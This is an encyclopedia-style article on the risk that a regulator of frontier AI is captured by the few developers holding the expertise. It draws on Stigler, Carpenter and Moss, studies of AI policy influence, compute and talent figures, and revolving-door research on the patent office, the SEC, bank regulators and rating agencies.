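# Industry capture of an AGI regulator when a few developers hold the expertise

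## What industry capture means for a regulator of the most advanced AI

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body set up to control an industry ends up working for it. In industry capture, the most common form, the regulated firms persistently steer regulation away from the public interest and toward their own. The idea developed around railways, airlines and banks. People now also worry about capture in the regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, because some want a public body with power to set, apply or enforce rules on the most advanced general-purpose systems.

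An AGI authority would regulate a very small industry. A few frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable models. They also employ many of the people who understand those models and hold most of the data on how they behave, so the authority would have to get much of its staff, information and technical judgment from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

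### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The modern argument about industry capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists of his day assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public, and that a regulator who favoured the firms was failing at that purpose.

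Stigler starts from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Cash subsidies have the drawback that new firms will enter the industry to share them, which control of entry prevents. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

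Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little, and finding out about the issue takes more effort than the loss is worth. The firms each stand to gain a great deal, so they organise and reward political parties with the two things a party needs, "votes and resources". Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more into influencing politics, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

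Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s did follow the pattern he predicted, with tighter limits where railways ran short hauls and so had most to fear from trucks. He also tried to use the size of 11 occupations and their concentration in cities to explain when states began licensing them, but only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers attached it to him.

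Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to how Stigler and his followers drew their conclusions. Stigler advised scholars to infer a law's true purpose from its effects, but every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. One economist noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust, and presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia or broad public support for the rule would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

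Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more strictly. It is a result or process in which regulation, as written or as applied, shifts "consistently or repeatedly" to favour the regulated firms at the public's expense, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". So a safety rule that happens to suit Google better than a start-up is capture only if Google worked to bend the rule. Carpenter's test of evidence requires proof of each part of the definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common.

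The definition also needs an account of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether policy has drifted from them toward the industry. That works best where a legislature has said clearly what it wants.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express this algebraically in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book. In their notation, B is a regulation's benefits, K is its costs, and C is the public's loss from capture. The regulation is worth having if B − K exceeds a cutoff η, which may be zero. Capture is weak if B − K − C still exceeds η and strong if it falls short, so the critical value of C is B − K − η.

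In a hypothetical example, a testing rule for AI models has benefits of 100 and costs of 40. If the developers' influence wastes 30, the public still comes out 30 ahead and should want the rule repaired. If it wastes 70, the public loses 10 and would be better off with no rule or a new one.

Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a case for deregulation. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, based largely on case studies of American agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation. Their judgment may not carry over to AI, because if the main benefit of an AGI authority were preventing a rare disaster, nobody could estimate C from the years without one.

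### Rules too weak and rules too heavy

"Capture" can refer to two nearly opposite outcomes. Stigler meant rules so burdensome that they keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weaker than the statute or the public interest calls for.

Corrosion can happen quietly, without the legislature repealing any law. The agency can loosen its rules, enforce them less, or use its jurisdiction to block a stricter regulator. Carpenter and Moss point to two federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and thrifts they supervised.

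Barriers to entry are harder to interpret, because a good rule can raise them by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), which describes how the economist Sam Peltzman later softened Stigler's view, gives the example of drug approval. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can bear the expense far more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, had a similar side effect, and many smaller banks left the market. Requiring a licence to train large AI models could have the same effect, whether or not any developer had lobbied for it.

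The two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies. When capture has created an entry barrier, reformers can lighten the rules, exempt small firms or repeal the whole scheme. Those changes would give firms that had practised corrosive capture what they wanted, so the remedy in that case is tougher rules or, as Carpenter and Moss suggest, a replacement for the existing framework. The claim that frontier developers have captured AI policy is therefore not enough to identify a remedy without specifying the kind of capture.

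Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to weaken regulation is now probably more common than pressure for rules that shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, also grants that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades. In 2026, however, critics were accusing frontier developers of doing so. The paper also warns that lawyers, media companies, universities and health-care providers, whose livelihoods AI may threaten, could press the regulator too. Such pressure might badly distort an AGI authority's decisions, but it would not be industry capture, because it would not come from the regulated firms.

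### Four routes to a regulator

Future jobs are the most familiar route to capture. An official who expects to work for the industry later has a reason to keep on good terms with it now, even without an explicit offer. Stigler noted that politicians who are lawyers can collect their reward as business for their law firms, and ProMarket (2021) lists employment "in the political afterlife" among the ways producers repay politicians. People also move from companies into agencies, bringing contacts and habits of thought with them. Movement in both directions is usually called the revolving door.

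A developer can influence even officials who want nothing from the industry by controlling the information they get. It knows things about its systems that the regulator needs to know and cannot easily find out, which economists call information asymmetry. It can hold back an awkward test result, publish a flattering one, or overwhelm the agency with documents. Even a wholly public-spirited regulator can look much like a captured one from outside. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose analysis Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in a sufficiently complex field such a regulator may make decisions that seem to favour the industry, because it has to ask the industry how things work.

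Regulators can also be captured through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. They come to see problems as the industry does and sincerely believe that they serve the public by advancing its agenda. The lawyer Richard Olney expected something like this in 1892, when he advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission got, Olney wrote, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars often cite his letter but, as Carpenter and Moss observe, it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and does not show what the commission went on to do.

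Firms can also bypass the regulator and go to the elected president, minister or legislature with power to direct, fund or remove it. Stigler's theory mainly describes this kind of influence, in which the industry pays the party and the commission follows its political support. Threats of political retaliation may work as well as payments. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators said the oil companies had captured the offshore-drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter report, found that pressure in the industry's favour also came from voters and from elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims.

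### The case of AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) was an early attempt to find out which channels AI companies use to influence policy. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels and said which were most relevant to AI policy, and six came up most often.

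| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power for researchers whose work informs policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
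| Status | Officials' deference to the technical or social standing of company figures | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes telling legislators that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or steering a debate into engineering details that the companies know better than anyone else in the room. Most interviewees feared that the outcome would be weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business of "billion-dollar training runs". The interviewees named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation, which suggests that Carpenter and Moss's definition would be hard to apply. Most of them did not think that the industry had already captured American policy.

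Each count is the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important. It does not measure how often companies use the channel, how much it shifts policy, or whether the shift harms the public. Wei and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and they left out the developers' own staff, who are best placed to speak about intent. The interviews are also an imperfect guide to an AGI authority. In early 2024 no agency in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviews mostly concern how policy gets made and contain little about how a regulator works from the inside. The revolving door is not among the top six channels, but some interviewees expected it to matter more once rules were in force.

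*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a later project by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, sorted 100 published articles written around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, into 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and found 249 cases. That is a much larger body of material, but it describes what the articles reported. The lab's definition is also looser than Carpenter and Moss's and does not mention intent, so many of the 249 cases might not meet theirs.

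In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) reports Metcalf's (2025) argument that AI is especially prone to capture because of rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources. Each makes the others worse. Officials who mastered last year's models have to learn about this year's from the companies that built them, and if only a few companies can afford to build such models, there are few other people to ask.

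Dickinson cites the danger of capture as one reason to leave AI mostly to general law, such as liability for harm and contract law, without new rules specific to the technology. That conclusion needs an extra premise, because Metcalf's reasons suggest only that some capture is likely. To justify having no regulator, the loss from capture must exceed the regulator's whole net benefit.

An AGI authority with full powers would set safety requirements for the most advanced systems, test models or order others to test them, demand information from developers, and penalise or stop those that broke the rules. As of late 2026, no authority has all these powers. Small public testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department, fall well short. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers.

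The authority's designers will have to decide how far to insulate it from elected officials, for example by protecting its heads from removal or giving them fixed terms, their own budget and freedom from political review of their rules. Stigler's account seems to favour insulation, because if industries buy influence from parties, they will get less for their money when the parties cannot control the regulator. He also thought that a different kind of commission would require rewarding its members "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Yet Carpenter and Moss observe that when an agency weakens its own rules, it often does so because it has become more independent of the legislature, and no voter has approved the change. An insulated AGI authority would still recruit from the developers and rely on their data, and fewer politicians could overrule it if it began to favour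 them. Insulation could therefore make industry capture either more or less likely.

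## Measuring how far the regulator depends on a few developers

An AGI authority's exposure to industry capture will depend partly on how much it needs the developers, whatever its relationship with elected politicians. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI sits "almost entirely" in the companies being regulated.

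"Expertise" here covers five things the authority would need: people who know how to train a frontier model, people who know how to test one, access to models before their release, computing power to run them, and some knowledge of what goes on inside the companies, such as why managers decided that a model was safe to sell. The developers' hold on these varies a good deal. A rough way to judge each is to ask what the authority could still do if every developer stopped cooperating.

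### Who knows how to train the models

Companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five and Meta three, so these five developers made about half of the total. The Chinese company Alibaba made another 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, and a small specialised model counts as much as a flagship. So the five probably made more than half of the very strongest models.

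Universities, however, produced 68% of published AI papers in 2024 and industry only 11.5%, and industry's contribution to the hundred most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Academics may understand the science at least as well as the companies do, or the companies may have stopped publishing what they know. The index has evidence for the second explanation. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how much data they used to train them. A professor may therefore understand how to train a large model in general without knowing how OpenAI trained its latest one.

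Most young researchers also go to companies. In the United States and Canada, 63% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2024 and 32% stayed in academia, according to Stanford HAI. Government's share has been below 5% every year since 2010. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), which argues for more federal spending on AI research, gives an industry share of 41% for 2011 and 71% for 2022. The two series may not count the same people, so the lower figure for 2024 does not necessarily mean that industry's share has fallen. "Industry" here includes every company that hires an AI specialist, not just the five developers.

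People also leave the developers and take their know-how with them. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes several start-ups led by former OpenAI staff, including Periodic Labs, run by the researcher William Fedus, and Worktrace AI, run by the former product manager Angela Jiang. Such departures spread training knowledge beyond the five firms, but they do less to supply a regulator with independent people, because someone who leaves a developer can still depend on its managers for money. Worktrace's investors, for example, include OpenAI's head of ChatGPT and its strategy chief.

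### Unreleased models and internal decisions

A developer decides who sees a model before its release, unless the law requires otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has early access to models and describes its relations with the companies as close collaborations, but it cannot insist on access. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that no frontier company is legally required to listen to CAISSI. If the developers stopped cooperating, both bodies could test only models that were already on sale.

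A statute giving the authority a right to examine models before release might solve this problem, but more staff would not, however good they were. The authority depends completely on the developers at present, but a legislature could reduce that dependence unusually easily.

Much the same holds for a company's internal decisions. Von Knebel notes that developers increasingly make important decisions in private, and intellectual property rights protect much of the information a regulator would want. Recruits from a developer can explain how it used to weigh a safety concern against a launch date, but their knowledge starts to become outdated the day they leave. To learn about later decisions, the regulator needs documents and testimony, and the legal power to obtain them.

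### Computing power

Five frontier developers appear to have been using only a little over a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's use in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, which Epoch lists as SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, while the AI Index puts the world total at about 17.1 million. The individual estimates are loose (Google DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but even if all five developers were at the top of their ranges, almost half the world's capacity would be elsewhere.

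The authority would still have to obtain some of the rest. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta are frontier developers, and the other three rent out computing power to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the biggest. A regulator that rented its computers would therefore probably be renting from a company with a stake in its findings. Publicly owned computers avoid this problem. UK AISI, for example, has priority access to British public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

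Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories' share of the world's computing power could also grow much larger within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

A regulator needs enough computing power to check a company's claims for itself. This is less than a developer needs, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training and serving it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) sets a similar standard for universities, which it says should have enough capacity to test claims and identify risks "without dependence on the firms being evaluated". It warns that outside researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about their frontier systems.

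### Who knows how to test them

Testing skill is probably the most widespread of the five. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from universities and non-profits as well as industry. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that the institute had found. An outside body can evidently tell developers about weaknesses in their own models once it has access to them.

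*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a trial in which private consulting firms attempted technical AI safety work. The researchers approached 97 firms. Twenty applied, eight were invited, and five of those earned at least a conditional recommendation. The trial shows that competent testers work outside the frontier companies, but the eight firms had volunteered and been selected, so their results are weak evidence about the average consultancy.

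Sceptics of the premise add that open models, which anyone can download and study, trail closed ones by only months, so outsiders can practise on systems close to the frontier. The AI Index cites Olmo 3.1, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as an example of how well a small organisation can do. Olmo has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, but on a 2025 mathematics competition Olmo scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%.

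Practice on open models trains testers, but it helps less with the authority's hardest decisions, which concern a new model that can do things no open model can do yet. Even a lag of a few months between the new model and open ones may cover the whole period in which the authority has to decide whether to allow a release.

Good testing also costs money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI cautioned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that fails at a task on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one. Skilled testers without enough computing power could therefore unknowingly pass a dangerous model, or have to rely on the developer's better-funded tests.

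### What the public testing bodies can spend

Reports of CAISI's budget differ in whether they include a loan. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, an article in the government-technology outlet FedScoop. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

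| Body | Yearly amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| CAISSI | About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan |
| CAISSI, proposed | $20 million | A bill that the House science committee approved in mid-2026 |
| CAISSI, proposed | About $100 million | What the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need |
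| UK AISI | £66 million | The institute's own figure for its yearly funding |

Comparisons with Britain also vary with the choice of figure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding. Both imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The $10 million is the better guide to what CAISSI can plan on, because the loan runs out. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff.

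The EU's AI Office is hard to compare with the British and American bodies because it does much more than examine frontier models. The office, part of the European Commission, has work that ranges from supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act to encouraging European businesses to use AI. Its total budget or headcount would therefore overstate what it can put into examining frontier models. A fairer comparison would count only the staff who can run or check a technical test, and the money for their computing.

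Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while CAISSI's appropriation stayed the same. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is 5,000 times the centre's appropriation. As developers expand, a regulator on a fixed budget can afford a shrinking fraction of the computing they use. Von Knebel argues that a regulator short of money comes to rely more heavily on the companies for information, support and staff.

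Pay is part of the same problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Federal law caps most civil-service salaries, while developers can offer shares on top of salary, so comparing salaries alone will understate the gap. If an authority needed 150 specialists, paying them a hypothetical $200,000 each would cost $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's appropriation, before it had bought any computing power. Paying them $1 million each would cost $150 million a year, more than even Obernolte has in mind.

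### How many people are left to hire

When a few developers employ most of the experts, a regulator has few others to hire. In a hypothetical field of 5,000 people qualified to work for an AGI authority, suppose that 85% work at five developers. Only 750 work elsewhere, so an authority that needs 150 must hire one in five of them or recruit from the companies it regulates.

If N people are qualified, the developers employ a share s of them and the authority needs n, it must hire a fraction n / (N × (1 − s)) of the people the developers don't employ. An authority that needed 3% of the field would have to hire one in ten of those people if the developers employed 70% of the field, and three in five if they employed 95%.

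Most qualified people will not want the job, at least on government pay. If only one in ten of the 750 qualified people outside the developers would take it, the authority could fill at most 75 of its 150 specialist posts from that group and would have to fill the other half from the developers. Higher pay could therefore do as much for the authority's independence as a wider spread of talent.

Few real estimates of the outside pool exist, but there is one for consultancies. *How much technical talent is there?* examined 403 firms that offer machine-learning services and together employ about 3.3 million people. Using résumé data, it estimated that 1,121 of those people were highly technical machine-learning researchers. An authority that needed 150 would have to hire about 13% of them, but this figure is very uncertain. The study's 80% interval runs from 252 to 3,165 researchers, which puts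 the share between about 60% and 5%. The study also leaves out universities, non-profits and government laboratories, so the whole outside pool must be larger. However, a national authority that required security clearances could hire only some of these people, and some consultants may have developers as clients.

A looser definition gives a far larger pool. The AI Index counts about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States alone, more than a thousand for each of the authority's 150 posts. Most of them have never worked on anything like a frontier model. Whether the authority faces a shortage therefore depends largely on what each post requires. It might need frontier training experience for only 20 posts and fill the other 130 with cybersecurity specialists, statisticians, biologists and software engineers from many places.

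Those 20 would probably hold senior posts, where the dependence is already visible. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of AI safety as of a mid-2026 Transformer article, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. A regulator could hire most of its staff from elsewhere and still rely on a few former employees of the developers for its technical judgment.

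AI tools might reduce the number of people the authority needs. If they let 75 specialists do the work of 150, the authority in the invented example would have to hire only one in ten of the people outside the developers. In the consultancy study, no AI model passed the work trial that five of the eight firms passed, which is some reason for caution. But the study dates from March 2026 and models have improved quickly since, so they might be useful now, especially for running routine tests.

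The best of these tools come from the same few companies. An authority that used OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI's next model would replace one kind of dependence with another, because the company could change the tool, raise its price or withdraw it. Running an open model on publicly owned computers would avoid that, but the assistant would be weaker.

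## Hiring from the developers and losing staff to them

An AGI authority would probably hire much of its senior technical staff from the developers, and it would lose many of them to the same companies, which pay far more than a government usually can. Researchers have studied similar movement between regulators and industry in patents, securities law, banking, credit ratings and insurance, with conflicting results. Officials who later joined the industry had been more lenient towards it than their colleagues in some settings and stricter in others.

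### Why a later job might make a regulator softer or tougher

Economists call it rent-seeking or quid pro quo when officials go easy on a firm in the hope of a job there. If this is widespread, we would expect officials who leave for the industry to have been more lenient than those who stay, and most lenient toward the firms that later hired them.

The incentive reverses if firms hire regulators for their skill. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) takes this idea from two economists, Che (1995) and Salant (1995). In Che's model, officials invest in either technical expertise or useful connections, depending on which their future employers want. Salant suggested that officials might enforce the rules aggressively to demonstrate their competence to future employers.

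This kind of toughness can also do harm. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a "regulatory schooling" view, in which officials favour needlessly complex rules because companies will pay more for somebody who understands them.

Recruits from the industry know how its products work and where the weak points are. They may also have friends there, own shares in their former employers and hope to go back. But a researcher who resigned from a developer over safety might be stricter with it than a career civil servant would be, so the net effect is hard to predict. Hiring from industry is also the part of the revolving door that researchers know least about. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022), who study moves from banks to their supervisors, note that earlier work looked almost entirely at moves in the other direction.

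### Evidence of favours to future employers

Some of the most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, analysed just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Examiners who left to practise patent law mostly joined law firms that file applications for inventors. While still at the office, these examiners had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, depending on which other differences the analysis controlled for.

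Patents suit this kind of study because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones from a firm they like. Even junior examiners have a lot of discretion, since busy supervisors approve most of their decisions without much scrutiny.

Tabakovic and Wollmann model the examiner's decision as y = θx + η + ε, where y is the protection the examiner grants a firm, x is how much the examiner wants to work there, and η + ε is the protection the examiner believes the firm should receive. They define capture as θ > 0.

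However, η and x may rise together. An examiner who admires a firm's applications might both approve more of them and apply for a job there, and the records would then look like favouritism even if θ were zero. Similarly, a tester at an AGI authority might believe that Anthropic builds safer models, pass them for that reason, and later go to work there.

To get around this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for reasons an examiner might want a job at a firm that are unrelated to the merits of its patent applications, such as the firm's location. Examiners who later left the patent office tended to find jobs near their old universities, and they had granted more patents to firms in those areas, while examiners who stayed had not. The examiners who left had also granted patents at rates 6.2% to 11% higher to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, even though those firms never hired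 them.

The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and it seems to have lowered standards. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality.

Staff at an AGI authority who are lenient toward possible employers could end up being lenient toward the whole industry, because any of the five developers might hire a person who can test a frontier model. The developers are also expanding quickly, and the patent examiners favoured possible employers most when those firms were expanding quickly.

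Tabakovic and Wollmann do not, however, claim to have found deals between examiners and law firms. They point out that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would leave the same pattern in the data. If an examiner favored a law firm entirely on her own initiative, that would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent and action by the industry, but the public would be no better off.

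Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but they too judge firms that might hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. It found no sign of inflation in those analysts' ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

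The officials in charge can behave in the same way. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of the commissioners who lead insurance regulation in US states. 38% went on to work in the insurance industry, and while in office this group had been more lenient about whether insurers had enough capital. Insurers in these commissioners' states overstated their capital by up to 10% during the 2008 financial crisis. The link alone does not prove that the hope of a job caused the leniency, because a commissioner who already sympathised with insurers might have been both more lenient and more likely to join one.

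The practice appears still to be common in more recent figures. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* reports that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade earlier went directly into the industry.

### Evidence that future jobs reward toughness

deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007, about 31% of whom later left for private law firms. They judged how aggressive each lawyer had been by the damages collected, by whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and by whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

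Lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for this work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely.

The difference from the patent office may come from what the employers wanted. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC enforces aggressively, while a firm that files patents does better when examiners are lenient.

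On some measures, however, lawyers heading for specialist firms had been softer if they worked in Washington, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC chose to file, so it would miss a lawyer who had quietly steered the agency away from suing a company. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". An AGI authority's most valuable favours, such as a decision not to order a test, might be just as hard to see.

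The SEC study contains one of the few measurements of recruits from industry. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is mildly encouraging for an authority that has to hire from the developers, but it may not apply to a former OpenAI researcher, who has had one employer, while a defence lawyer has many clients.

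Bank regulators' careers also fit poorly with the idea that officials trade leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that slightly more people left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and many more joined the regulators. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve", because total movements cannot show whether a particular examiner did a particular bank a favour.

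Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects among 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked the analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt and measured their accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected those ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious underwriting bank. The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When the likelihood of moving to a bank rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

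Yet optimism about a particular bank's deals did raise an analyst's chance of a job at that bank. ProMarket adds that, in their last year at Moody's, analysts began to rate their future employers less accurately.

A company may also hire a former regulator because it wants to become safer. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster examined executives whom American financial firms hired from their regulators between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day of the announcement, which could reflect investors expecting either favours or good advice. In the following quarter, however, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and firms reduced their borrowing. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years on either side of the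 hire. Because they could see only publicly disclosed enforcement, they conclude only that any favours were "not flagrant".

A former official could therefore do some good inside a developer, and a rule that kept her out would sacrifice that benefit.

### Which of these settings resemble AI

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Researchers tested whether patent examiners and corporate credit analysts favoured a particular future employer, but looked at how tough SEC lawyers and bank regulators were in general. Kempf's analysts show that people can be more accurate overall and still favour one firm. Good average performance at an AGI authority would therefore be weak reassurance, since a favour to one of five developers could affect a large part of the industry.

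The incentives would also differ between jobs at the regulator. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw that the developer missed shows a skill the developer hires for, so hoping for a job there may well make her more thorough. An official who refuses to let a model go on sale costs the developer money without showing any comparable skill, so her position is closer to that of the insurance commissioners.

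Researchers know less about senior officials than about their staff, and *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on SEC staff as inconclusive. A study of 192 high-ranking officials at the European Union's three main financial regulators, summarised in King's College London's *Why revolving door in top financial sector jobs*, found that their experience was mostly in policy and regulation, not in the technical business of banks. Senior staff at an AGI authority would have quite different backgrounds if they had trained frontier models.

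In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue that revolving-door restrictions should vary with the agency, the official's seniority and the job the official takes. For an AGI authority, this might mean stricter limits on the people who decide about releases than on those who run the tests.

### Recent moves between governments and AI developers

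Several senior technical staff at the British and American testing bodies once worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But governments can sometimes recruit leaders from elsewhere. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute chose Adam Beaumont, formerly AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

Developers have been hiring from government too. Dean Ball advised the White House on emerging technology for much of 2025, moved to a think tank, and announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). At the White House he had helped produce the administration's AI Action Plan. Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying that his new team would help OpenAI's leaders shape policy on frontier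 AI.

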